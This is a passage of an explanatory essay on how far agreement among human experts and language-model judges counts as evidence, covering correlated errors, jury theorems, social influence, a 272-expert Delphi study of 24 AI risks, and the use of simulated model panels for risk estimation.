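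Newer models seem no more independent of one another than older ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. This matters for organisers who replace human experts with simulated ones.

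### Human annotators and the limits of the measure

Kohli also estimated the effective number for ten people and got 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three sets of sentences, roughly twice the figures for the models. By the same formula, the effective number for nine people would be about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

The comparison probably makes people look more independent than they are. For each sentence pair, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred that people had given, rather than following the same ten people throughout, so the calculation could not detect habits that two annotators shared across many pairs. It also treated the most common human answer as correct. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their shared mistake would count as the truth and the models' correct reading as an error. People may well be more independent than language models, but these figures only weakly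 support a precise ratio.

A high effective number of votes doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weaker ones, the panel of 11 had 3.8 effective votes, and its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time. The three strong models from different companies had only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Adding people who know little about a subject can make a panel more independent in the same way, because their mistakes are not shared with the other members.

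A low mean correlation can also hide a group of assessors who make the same mistakes. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that a group of models with a common bias was wrong together on more and more items. After they had altered a fifth of the key, the measured correlation had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number had risen from 3.4 to 6.0, yet about a fifth of the decisions with the strongest support were now wrong. Similarly, if five of the chatbot's nine assessors are engineers who share a mistaken assumption, they can outvote the other four on every risk it affects. The mean correlation can stay low because the other four make different mistakes. An organiser should therefore check the correlation between each pair of assessors before relying on the mean.

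Ignoring correlation can produce false confidence in surveys too. Ten models that each judge 100 items supply 1,000 votes, but these are not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues treated such votes as independent for many samples of 100 items and found a statistically significant difference between two sets of responses in 79 per cent of the samples. When they counted each item once, they found a significant difference in 52 per cent.

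### Shared evidence sets a ceiling

The table of effective numbers suggests that adding assessors always helps a little. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show why even this gain has a limit. Jurors all rely on the same evidence presented in court, since none of them saw the crime. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a thousand jurors will be misled as easily as twelve. Someone who knew that the defendant was innocent and saw ten jurors vote "guilty" would expect the eleventh to do the same, so the votes are not independent given the truth.

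In this model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. Adding jurors therefore makes the majority more likely to match the ideal reading, but that reading is wrong whenever the evidence misleads. The probability of a correct verdict approaches, but never exceeds, the probability that the evidence points to the truth.

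The same limit applies to the chatbot. Suppose all the assessors rely on one published study of similar apps. Such a study would point to a risk 90 per cent of the time if the risk were real, and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. With a 10 per cent prior, and however many assessors flag the risk, its probability cannot rise above

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If a million assessors all flagged it, their agreement would show only that they had understood the study. A second, independent study that was equally reliable and had the same result would raise the probability to 90 per cent, even if only one assessor read both. An organiser who can afford either 40 more assessors or one more study should therefore usually choose the study.

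Mathematicians can keep the independence condition by requiring that votes be independent given everything that influences them in common, including misleading studies. But the *Jury Theorems* entry explains that, while assessors may be right about most risks, they are unlikely to be right more than half the time about those for which the shared evidence misleads. For example, if the maker's week-long test shows only cheerful users, most people who trust it will dismiss the loss of friendships. The entry describes a newer theorem that allows for this, under which larger groups still do better, but even an infinitely large group can be wrong.

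### Where shared errors come from in human panels

Assessors can make the same mistakes without meeting. In the lecture *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, Franz Dietrich gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, just before the financial crisis. They shared theoretical assumptions about the economy, and they had all seen bank balance sheets that looked safe. An organiser who interviewed them separately would still have found strong agreement.

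Shared reading is probably the most common cause of shared errors in AI, where a few reports and incidents supply most of the evidence. It is hard to detect because two assessors may cite different articles that are based on the same experiment. The organiser's material can also cause shared errors, as the 25 per cent starting figure probably did in the malware study.

Training influences what people count as a risk. Computer scientists learn to look for faults that they can reproduce, so 30 of them might all overlook a harm that takes two years to develop, even if they had read entirely different reports.

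Assessors who work for the same employer share knowledge and incentives. Engineers at the chatbot's maker have seen the same internal tests, and all of them would suffer if the company postponed the release. Funders also create agreement, but more slowly. A foundation that worries about one kind of danger pays for research on it, and after ten years there are many more experts on that danger than on others. If an organiser then invites the leading experts and most of them name that danger, part of their agreement is the foundation's original opinion counted many times, so the vote is poor evidence that the foundation was right, even though it may have been.

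The *Jury Theorems* entry lists noise and heat among the influences that can impair everyone's judgment at once. Fatigue at the end of a long workshop could also make a panel's members err together.

Removing every common cause would be a mistake, because some of them make people better informed. An assessor who reads nothing is independent but has no useful judgment to add. Similarly, when assessors discuss their evidence, each gains more of it, which should improve their answers. But they also end up with the same evidence, so their agreement afterwards means less.

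### When assessors see each other's answers

In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues tested the effect of seeing other people's answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some students saw no answers from others, some saw their group's average, and some saw all of their group's answers.

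When students saw others' answers, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate didn't become reliably more accurate. The range of answers narrowed so much that the truth was more often near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident. Anyone who took the narrow range as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger for groups that start with a bias, since their answers gather around the biased value and look like agreement.

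Other experiments have found benefits from seeing other people's answers. In a guessing game in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people estimated proportions in groups of six and saw each other's answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third. Nearly all the gain came from seeing the others' answers once. *Crowd control* found that the group's estimates improved too. People tend to underestimate large quantities, but they paid more attention to others' estimates when those were higher than their own, which partly corrected the error. The researchers caution that their experimental design could have caused this.

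Distinguishing individual accuracy from group accuracy resolves some of the conflict. A person whose guess is far too high usually improves by moving towards the average, even if the average doesn't change. The psychologist Simon Farrell made this point about Lorenz and colleagues' data, in which individual answers did improve.

A group's accuracy also depends on who influences whom. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that group estimates improved when everyone was equally connected, but followed one person's opinion when that person was at the centre of the network. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the result depends on how people's first answers are distributed as well as on the structure of the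 network. The same panel design could therefore improve estimates of one risk and worsen estimates of another, and an organiser who doesn't know the truth cannot tell which is happening.

For unprecedented risks, the safest policy is to use both the assessors' first private answers and their final ones, but for different purposes. The final answers may be the better estimate, since people have had a chance to correct mistakes. The first answers are the better measure of agreement, because nobody had yet seen what the others thought. If 4 of the chatbot's 9 assessors flagged a risk at first and 8 did so after discussion, the organiser should report both numbers. The four who changed their minds may have heard a good argument, but their new answers are not independent evidence of the risk.

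### Inferring error rates without known answers

So far the organiser has needed questions with known answers to measure the assessors' reliability. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates reliability without known answers. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had each judged the same patients' fitness for surgery, with no record of who was right.

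The Dawid-Skene algorithm starts with provisional answers, usually those of the majority. It compares each assessor with these answers and estimates how often that assessor flags real risks and false ones. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each risk is real, as in the example with six flags out of nine, but with separate factors for each assessor. The new probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the algorithm repeats both steps until they stop changing.

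An assessor who flags 14 of 20 apparently real risks and 16 of 80 apparently false ones gets a factor of 3.5 for each flag. An assessor who flags half of each group gets a factor of 1, so the algorithm ignores their flags. This works well when assessors err independently, because careful people agree with each other more often than careless people do.

The algorithm fails when people agree for reasons other than being right. Suppose six of the chatbot's nine assessors are engineers who have read the same report and give identical answers, which are right 70 per cent of the time. The other three are relatives of users, who judge independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time. The engineers form the majority on every risk, so their answers become the provisional answers, and the algorithm estimates their accuracy at 100 per cent. Each relative agrees with them 62 per cent of the time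 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so the algorithm estimates each relative's accuracy at 62 per cent. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the engineers still determine every answer. A majority vote among the relatives alone would have been right about 90 per cent of the time.

In Kohli's main test, the algorithm got 70.7 per cent correct, slightly below the 72.0 per cent for a majority vote. It did slightly better than the majority vote on one of the other sets of sentences. Weighting the models by their true accuracy hardly helped either, and Kohli concluded that no weighting could make up for correlated votes.

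That conclusion may be too strong. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrowed a model from the physics of magnets that includes a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. It can discount agreement between judges who nearly always agree, and it can allow for pairs who agree more often on one kind of item than on another. With six language models as judges, it beat a weighted vote that assumed independence on all three tasks they tried:

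| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Model with pairwise dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 61% | 68% |

These gains are useful, but Balasubramanian and colleagues had between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task to learn the pattern from. Nine assessors form 36 pairs, and the full model has 91 parameters. If the nine vote on 50 risks, they give 450 answers, far too few to estimate those parameters reliably.

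For a panel of that size, the organiser can ask assessors what they based their answers on and group those who name the same source. Suppose five of the six people who flagged the loss of friendships had read the same newspaper article and had no other reason. If their five flags count as one and the remaining assessors judged independently, there are two flags against three dissenting votes, and the probability that the risk is real falls from 91.5 per cent to 7 per cent, below the initial 10 per cent. The answers will be incomplete because people don't always know where their opinions come from, but the question adds only one line to the form.

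## A study of 272 experts rating 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest attempts to rate a whole list of AI risks. The Delphi study, led by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated the 24 subdomains of MIT's merged risk list and, on average, gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. How much weight this result deserves depends mostly on what counted as a catastrophe and how much the experts' answers differed.

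### Who took part

The researchers recruited experts by emailing people from a database they had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues, opening a public form for self-nominations, and approaching others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two methods, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20 per cent) completed the survey. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

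People who are worried about AI are probably more likely to accept such an invitation, and even more likely to fill in a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Two were in Africa and three were in Latin America and the Caribbean. Nine worked for companies that build the most advanced models. The entry requirements also excluded people who know a system only from using it, such as the companion chatbot's users and their families.

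Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This rule keeps out uninformed guesses, but people who have chosen to work on a risk tend to think it is serious.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how the data were collected, analysed or reported. Many of the experts are also among the paper's 188 authors, but a core team of five designed the study and analysed the answers.

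### What counted as a catastrophe

Experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. For each risk, they distributed 100 points over the five levels, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20 per cent probability of that outcome. MIT FutureTech reproduces the question with the study's charts.

The experts answered the question for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

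The researchers described each level in ten areas of harm. Three of these areas show how the scale worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
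| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Reaching the threshold in any one area counted as a catastrophe, and the financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost a year's work, the loss would be $100 billion, even if society as a whole was flourishing. In other comments, on fraud, cyberattacks and false information, experts put the threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably by dividing $100 billion by five, and concluded that AI had already passed it. On that reading, a catastrophe can be the sum of many smaller losses, and the right answer for fraud would be close to 100 per cent, but an expert who was thinking of a million deaths would have been answering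 a different question.

The thresholds in other areas are uneven too. The example of catastrophic damage to infrastructure is "multiple countries without power". This would fit the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which lasted less than a day, although the same entry also includes collapse on a continental scale. Saeri and colleagues admit that the examples may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The financial scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers introduced this gap when they raised the lower limit for "catastrophic", after experts in a pilot test objected that some existing losses already exceeded $10 billion.

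Saeri and colleagues therefore describe the probabilities as summaries of what the experts believe, not as calibrated estimates of how often such harms occur. They chose 10 per cent as a convenient threshold for comparing the 24 risks, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across that threshold.

### The estimates for the top risks

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

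| Risk | People who claimed expertise | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

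"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own conduct. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the severity levels from 1 to 5 and averages them, weighted by probability. Like any average of numbered bands, this score can understate the worst harms, and it hides important differences between risks. For example, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same score, even though the experts thought dangerous capabilities were about five percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe.

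The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the experts' answers and seeing how much the mean changes. The intervals show how much the result might differ with other experts of the same kind. The interval for false information extends below 10 per cent, so another panel might well have counted fewer or more than 18 risks. The intervals don't measure how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

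Bootstrapping also treats every expert as an independent source. If the correlation between their errors were 0.2, the 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities would provide about as much information as five independent experts. Nobody knows the true correlation, but these experts probably read many of the same reports, and some of them recruited each other.

### How far the experts disagreed

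The probabilities in the table are means, which a minority of very high answers can raise. Saeri and colleagues don't report the medians, or how much the estimates changed between rounds, in the text or tables of their paper or its supplement. They have published their data, so others could calculate both.

The intervals allow a rough estimate of how widely the answers were spread. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated that risk, the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) was about 27 percentage points. For weapons and cyberattacks it was about 29. Both are larger than the corresponding means. Because no answer can be below zero, this suggests that many experts gave low answers and a smaller number gave very high ones. The typical expert probably put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities well below the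 mean of 21.5 per cent. The wide spread fits Saeri and colleagues' remark that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

Before revising their answers, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, the comments behind them and an AI-written summary of those comments. Some were clearly persuaded, including one who rated schools and universities two points more vulnerable on a five-point scale after reading others' comments. Another kept to an earlier estimate and wondered how much bias there was in everyone's habit of shifting by a round number. Without the first-round figures for comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the final agreement existed before the experts influenced each other.

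### What mitigations changed

With pragmatic mitigations, the experts lowered their estimates for every risk. Dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent, and weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12 per cent. The only other risks still above 10 per cent were environmental harm (12 per cent), inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) and power centralisation (11 per cent). Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional drop, from 16.6 to 7 per cent. None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

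These reductions are the experts' judgments, not measured effects of any policy. The researchers kept the scenario vague because they feared that a specific budget would influence the answers, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another binding laws. Risks that started high also had more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues cannot distinguish this effect from a belief that those risks are easier to reduce. They also did not ask which measures would work. The persistence of power centralisation is more informative because the experts gave a reason for it. They said that the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it, which technical safeguards would not change.

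### Where the panel reached consensus

The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven groups and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They rated users and other affected people the most vulnerable groups, usually with a median of 4 or 5, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and to the developers of general-purpose AI.

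Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus threshold only to these ratings. At least 90 per cent of answers had to lie within one point of the median. According to the main text, more than 60 per cent also had to be exactly on the median, but the supplement gives 50 per cent and the figure captions omit this condition. The researchers did not apply the threshold to severity because each expert had given a distribution instead of a single rating. The study's most quoted figures are therefore averages that did not have to meet its definition of consensus.

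The experts reached consensus 81 per cent of the time when the median for a group was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but only 14 per cent of the time when it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The width of the consensus window, one point either side of the median, cannot explain this difference. The window covers three of the five categories when the median is 3 and only two when it is 5, which should have made consensus easier to reach at 3.

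But other features of the scale could explain part of the difference. Because 5 is the highest category, it can be the median only if more than half of the experts chose it, which automatically meets the supplement's 50 per cent condition. A panel that splits 20, 15, 30, 15 and 20 per cent across the five categories has a median of 3, even though only 30 per cent chose 3. The top category also hides differences between experts who would have gone higher. Saeri and colleagues' conclusion that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable is plausible, but the contrast between 81 and 14 per cent probably exaggerates the pattern.

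Experts disagreed about responsibility partly because they disagreed about what the word means. One rated regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that holding them responsible would be like blaming judges for crimes. Others thought regulators existed to protect the public. Saeri and colleagues regard such disputes as mostly about values, and disputes over vulnerability as mostly about facts.

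### Top concerns and the case of AI welfare

The experts also chose up to three risks that worried them most, this time from all 24, including those outside their field. Their choices were widely scattered:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
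| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had each picked three risks at random, 12.5 per cent of them would have picked any given risk. About twice that share picked the leading risk, but nearly three-quarters left it out, so the experts did not agree on a single priority.

The two rankings also differ. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which covers emotional dependence on a companion chatbot and weakened social ties, came eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not have captured everything that worried the experts. That seems likely here, since none of its ten areas covers loneliness or lost friendships. An expert could count these only by converting them into harms the scale does cover, such as suicides or financial losses.

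The scale had a more obvious problem with AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed. None of the ten areas included harm to an AI system, and neither did the lists of groups and sectors. The researchers told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. Some rated the chance that AI systems would suffer, while others rated the harm to people from bad decisions by those who wrongly believe that AI systems can suffer. One expert thought the risk was almost certainly not real but, if real, possibly many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, which is hard to express on a five-level scale.

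Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the main figures for this reason, published its ratings in the supplement, and warned readers not to take low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant. That was the right decision, but it is somewhat inconsistent with the headline claim that "all 24" risks have at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which counts AI welfare even though the researchers consider its ratings unclear.

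### Comparison with trained forecasters

Experts on AI risk are not necessarily good at estimating probabilities. Saeri and colleagues chose them because telling 24 technical risks apart takes specialist knowledge, but accept that people with a record of accurate forecasts might be better calibrated.

The best-known comparison of the two groups is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments. They worked in teams for months, exchanging arguments and trying to change each other's minds. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. Saeri and colleagues quote only the 3 per cent figure and attribute it to the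 tournament's forecasters in general.

The study reports that earlier tournaments' estimates for 2030 put the probability of an AI catastrophe between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone, 21.5 per cent, is at least 60 times as high. But a catastrophe in the tournaments meant the death of about 800 million people, while the panel's threshold was a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. No simple correction can make the figures comparable, so the tournament estimates neither confirm nor refute the panel's.

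Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because an order of magnitude on either side of 10 per cent covers 1 to 100 per cent. The forecasting question they cite also has a different threshold, 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion.

In the tournament, experts gave higher estimates of extreme risks than superforecasters did. This is often taken as evidence that experts exaggerate such risks, but the century isn't over, so nobody knows who was closer. Questions that have been settled provide better evidence. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared the predictions of 284 political and economic experts with what later happened. Specialists forecast events in their own field no better than well-informed outsiders did, and those who explained everything by one big theory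 did especially badly on long-range questions about their specialty. An expert who has spent ten years on a single AI risk may have similar trouble forecasting it. Still, Tetlock's experts were predicting elections, wars and economic growth, and had past cases to learn from.

The superforecasters have made mistakes in the other direction. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had estimated a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had estimated 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the questions with known answers, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

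This record weakens the case for replacing the experts' numbers with the superforecasters'. People who didn't expect AI to improve so fast may also have underestimated what it could do by 2030. But their surprise at AI's progress in mathematics is only indirect evidence about deaths or financial losses, since AI can become much more capable without causing a catastrophe. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their concern about the long term, so short-term accuracy doesn't show which group to believe.

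Further discussion might not settle it either. In a later project, the institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate the subject for about eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. A more useful test of the Delphi study would be to ask superforecasters its questions separately for deaths and financial losses. If their estimates were similar to the experts' for financial losses but much lower for deaths, the financial threshold would probably explain the 10 per cent figures.

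### Criticism of the headline figures

The experts estimated 24 risks separately and never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, as Saeri and colleagues point out. Some accounts of the study claim more than these answers support. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade press article, turns the separate estimates into a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe. If eighteen risks of 10 per cent each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. But the risks in the study overlap heavily, so several estimates may include the same disaster. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

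The researchers' own publicity is sometimes misleading too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* labels its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but they show the average probability the experts gave to a catastrophe. A reader would reasonably take the 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities to mean that about a fifth of the experts predicted a catastrophe.

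MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that most established frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would require action. The paper supports a similar claim with two American guidelines, both on dam safety. A real 10 per cent chance of a million deaths would be intolerable by any normal standard. But the panel's 10 per cent is an average of beliefs about many kinds of harm, some purely financial, and the paper says that the figure is not an objective threshold. The panel's estimate is a good reason to investigate a risk and, for the worst risks, to take precautions, but it cannot show by itself that a legal limit has been crossed.

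Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, presented the results as a list of what experts think deserves attention now. "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," he told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

A more basic objection is that the study lacks a comparison with a world without AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the study on an online forum, reader Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. He suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might simply have become associated with existing dangers because people now use it for almost everything. Archived copies of the discussion contain no reply.

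One member of the panel had raised nearly the same problem. If a flawed formula for kidney function keeps some patients from getting a transplant, the expert asked, should one count all the resulting deaths, or only those that the most plausible alternative would have avoided? The instructions didn't cover this. Fraud, cyberattacks and inequality all cause enormous losses without AI, so for them the choice could determine whether a risk reaches the catastrophic level. The researchers could have asked each expert for a second estimate of the same harm in a world without AI, and reported the difference.

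## Language models as risk assessors

Saeri and colleagues would have to invite their 272 experts back to ask how they would rate the same harms in a world without AI. A panel of language models could answer the extra question the same day. Researchers now use models both to estimate risks already described and to search for new ones, though the evidence is considerably better for estimating.

### Why organisers turn to models

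A human Delphi study usually takes months, and large ones take much longer. Lorenz and Fritz mention a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, that took several hundred experts several years. They repeated the malware study by Murray and colleagues using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to simulate five experts, which took five minutes and cost $1.69.

Human estimates also go out of date. If a new study of chatbot users' friendships appears, the maker of the companion chatbot probably won't reconvene its 40 assessors, but it could give the study to a model panel and run the procedure again. Lorenz and Fritz tried this with Bamber and colleagues' questions about melting ice sheets. When they added observations from after 2018 to the briefing, the GPT-5.1 panel's median estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent. Nobody yet knows whether the new estimates are better, and the researchers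 don't claim they are.

Rerunning a panel of language models also lets an organiser vary one thing at a time. The organiser can remove a piece of evidence and see whether the estimate changes, which wouldn't work with human experts because they cannot forget what they have read.

### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz released a procedure called Scalable Delphi in February 2026 and have since revised it. The organiser writes a briefing that defines the quantity to be estimated and sets out the evidence and assumptions. Five simulated experts, all running on the same language model, receive the briefing. Each also receives a persona, a short description of a profession, background and way of reasoning. The cybersecurity panel consisted of an intrusion detection specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

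The rounds follow the human Delphi method, except that the mediator who writes the anonymous summary is also a language model. Each simulated expert gives a best estimate, a plausible range and written reasons, and revises them in a second round. A program then combines the final answers by taking their mean, or their median if they are very uneven.

### Testing estimates that have no observable answer

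Nobody can observe the true probability that a criminal group would succeed with a particular model's help, so Lorenz and Fritz look for signs that the method is unreliable. A reliable panel should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it receives relevant evidence. They count agreement with human panels only as additional support, because human experts can be wrong too.

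For the questions with known answers, they used three benchmarks that record how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results and descriptions of the agents. With GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining results.

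The panel's performance also depended on the information it was given. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, correlations within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. With full information they were 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92. Revealing the agents' names accounted for most of the improvement. The models apparently had information about roughly how capable each agent was and placed the missing agent among those of similar capability.

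These results are good, but they come from a single round of answers, with no mediator and no revision. They support asking a language model for an estimate more than they support the Delphi procedure built around it. The task was also unusually easy because the panel could see the scores of similar agents. The chatbot's maker has no comparable data on how many friends users of similar apps have lost.

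The stated ranges did worse than the best estimates. They contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The simulated experts gave no confidence level for their ranges, so these figures don't measure overconfidence exactly. Still, a planner who prepared only for outcomes within the ranges would often be unprepared for what happened.

### Where model panels and human panels diverge

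On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of Murray and colleagues' panel A by an average of 5 percentage points, much less than the 16.6 points between the two human panels. GPT-5.1 therefore disagreed with panel B, and nobody knows which panel was right, so its agreement with panel A doesn't show that its estimates were accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either human panel.

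Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the larger ransomware study and the ice-sheet study. The models stayed fairly close to the human experts on probabilities, but differed more on quantities with no upper limit and on distant dates. These are some of the median estimates:

| Quantity | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers with the strongest AI help (10 without AI) | 30 | 27 | 175 |
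| Attempts per attacker with the strongest AI help (200 without AI) | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming | 120 mm | about 65 mm | about 65 mm |

The two models listed similar obstacles to growth in the number of attackers, such as law enforcement, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than six. An organiser could not have told from the models' reasons which estimate to use. For the ice sheets in 2300, the models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Two models can also agree with each other and still be far from the experts. Lorenz and Fritz describe the models' estimates as close to those of the human experts in the near term, but for 2050 under strong warming, both models' estimates were only about half the experts' figure.

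One disagreement came from an ambiguous question. The ransomware worksheet gave the share of victims who pay as 30 per cent and their average payment as $550,000. The researchers wanted an estimate of the payment by victims who pay, but the question could also mean the average over all victims, about $165,000. In each model's panel, four of the five simulated experts started from the lower figure, while the human experts started from $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started close to $550,000.

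Being able to find the misunderstanding and repeat the exercise is a real advantage, but they noticed the misunderstanding because they had human answers for comparison. An organiser who had replaced the human panel would have had to find the error in the models' records of their reasoning, and the written reasons that Claude's panel submitted did not mention the calculation.

The second round made this error worse. One simulated expert in Claude's panel understood the question as intended and initially answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary showed that the other estimates were much lower, it reduced its answer to $275,000. In GPT-5.1's panel, the only expert who understood the question as intended kept its estimate and explained why the others might be lower. Anonymous feedback is supposed to protect a well-informed minority, but it did so only in GPT-5.1's panel.

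### Five personas on one model

In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave answers that differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and 0.5 points after mediation. When Lorenz and Fritz instead gave the same persona to different models, the answers differed by 4.8 points before mediation and 4.4 points after it.

The choice of model therefore mattered more than the simulated profession. In a separate check on the malware questions, the researchers replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", and the panel's average moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points for Claude. A simulated malware analyst and a simulated compliance officer have different job descriptions but draw on the same training, whereas human professionals in those roles also have different experience.

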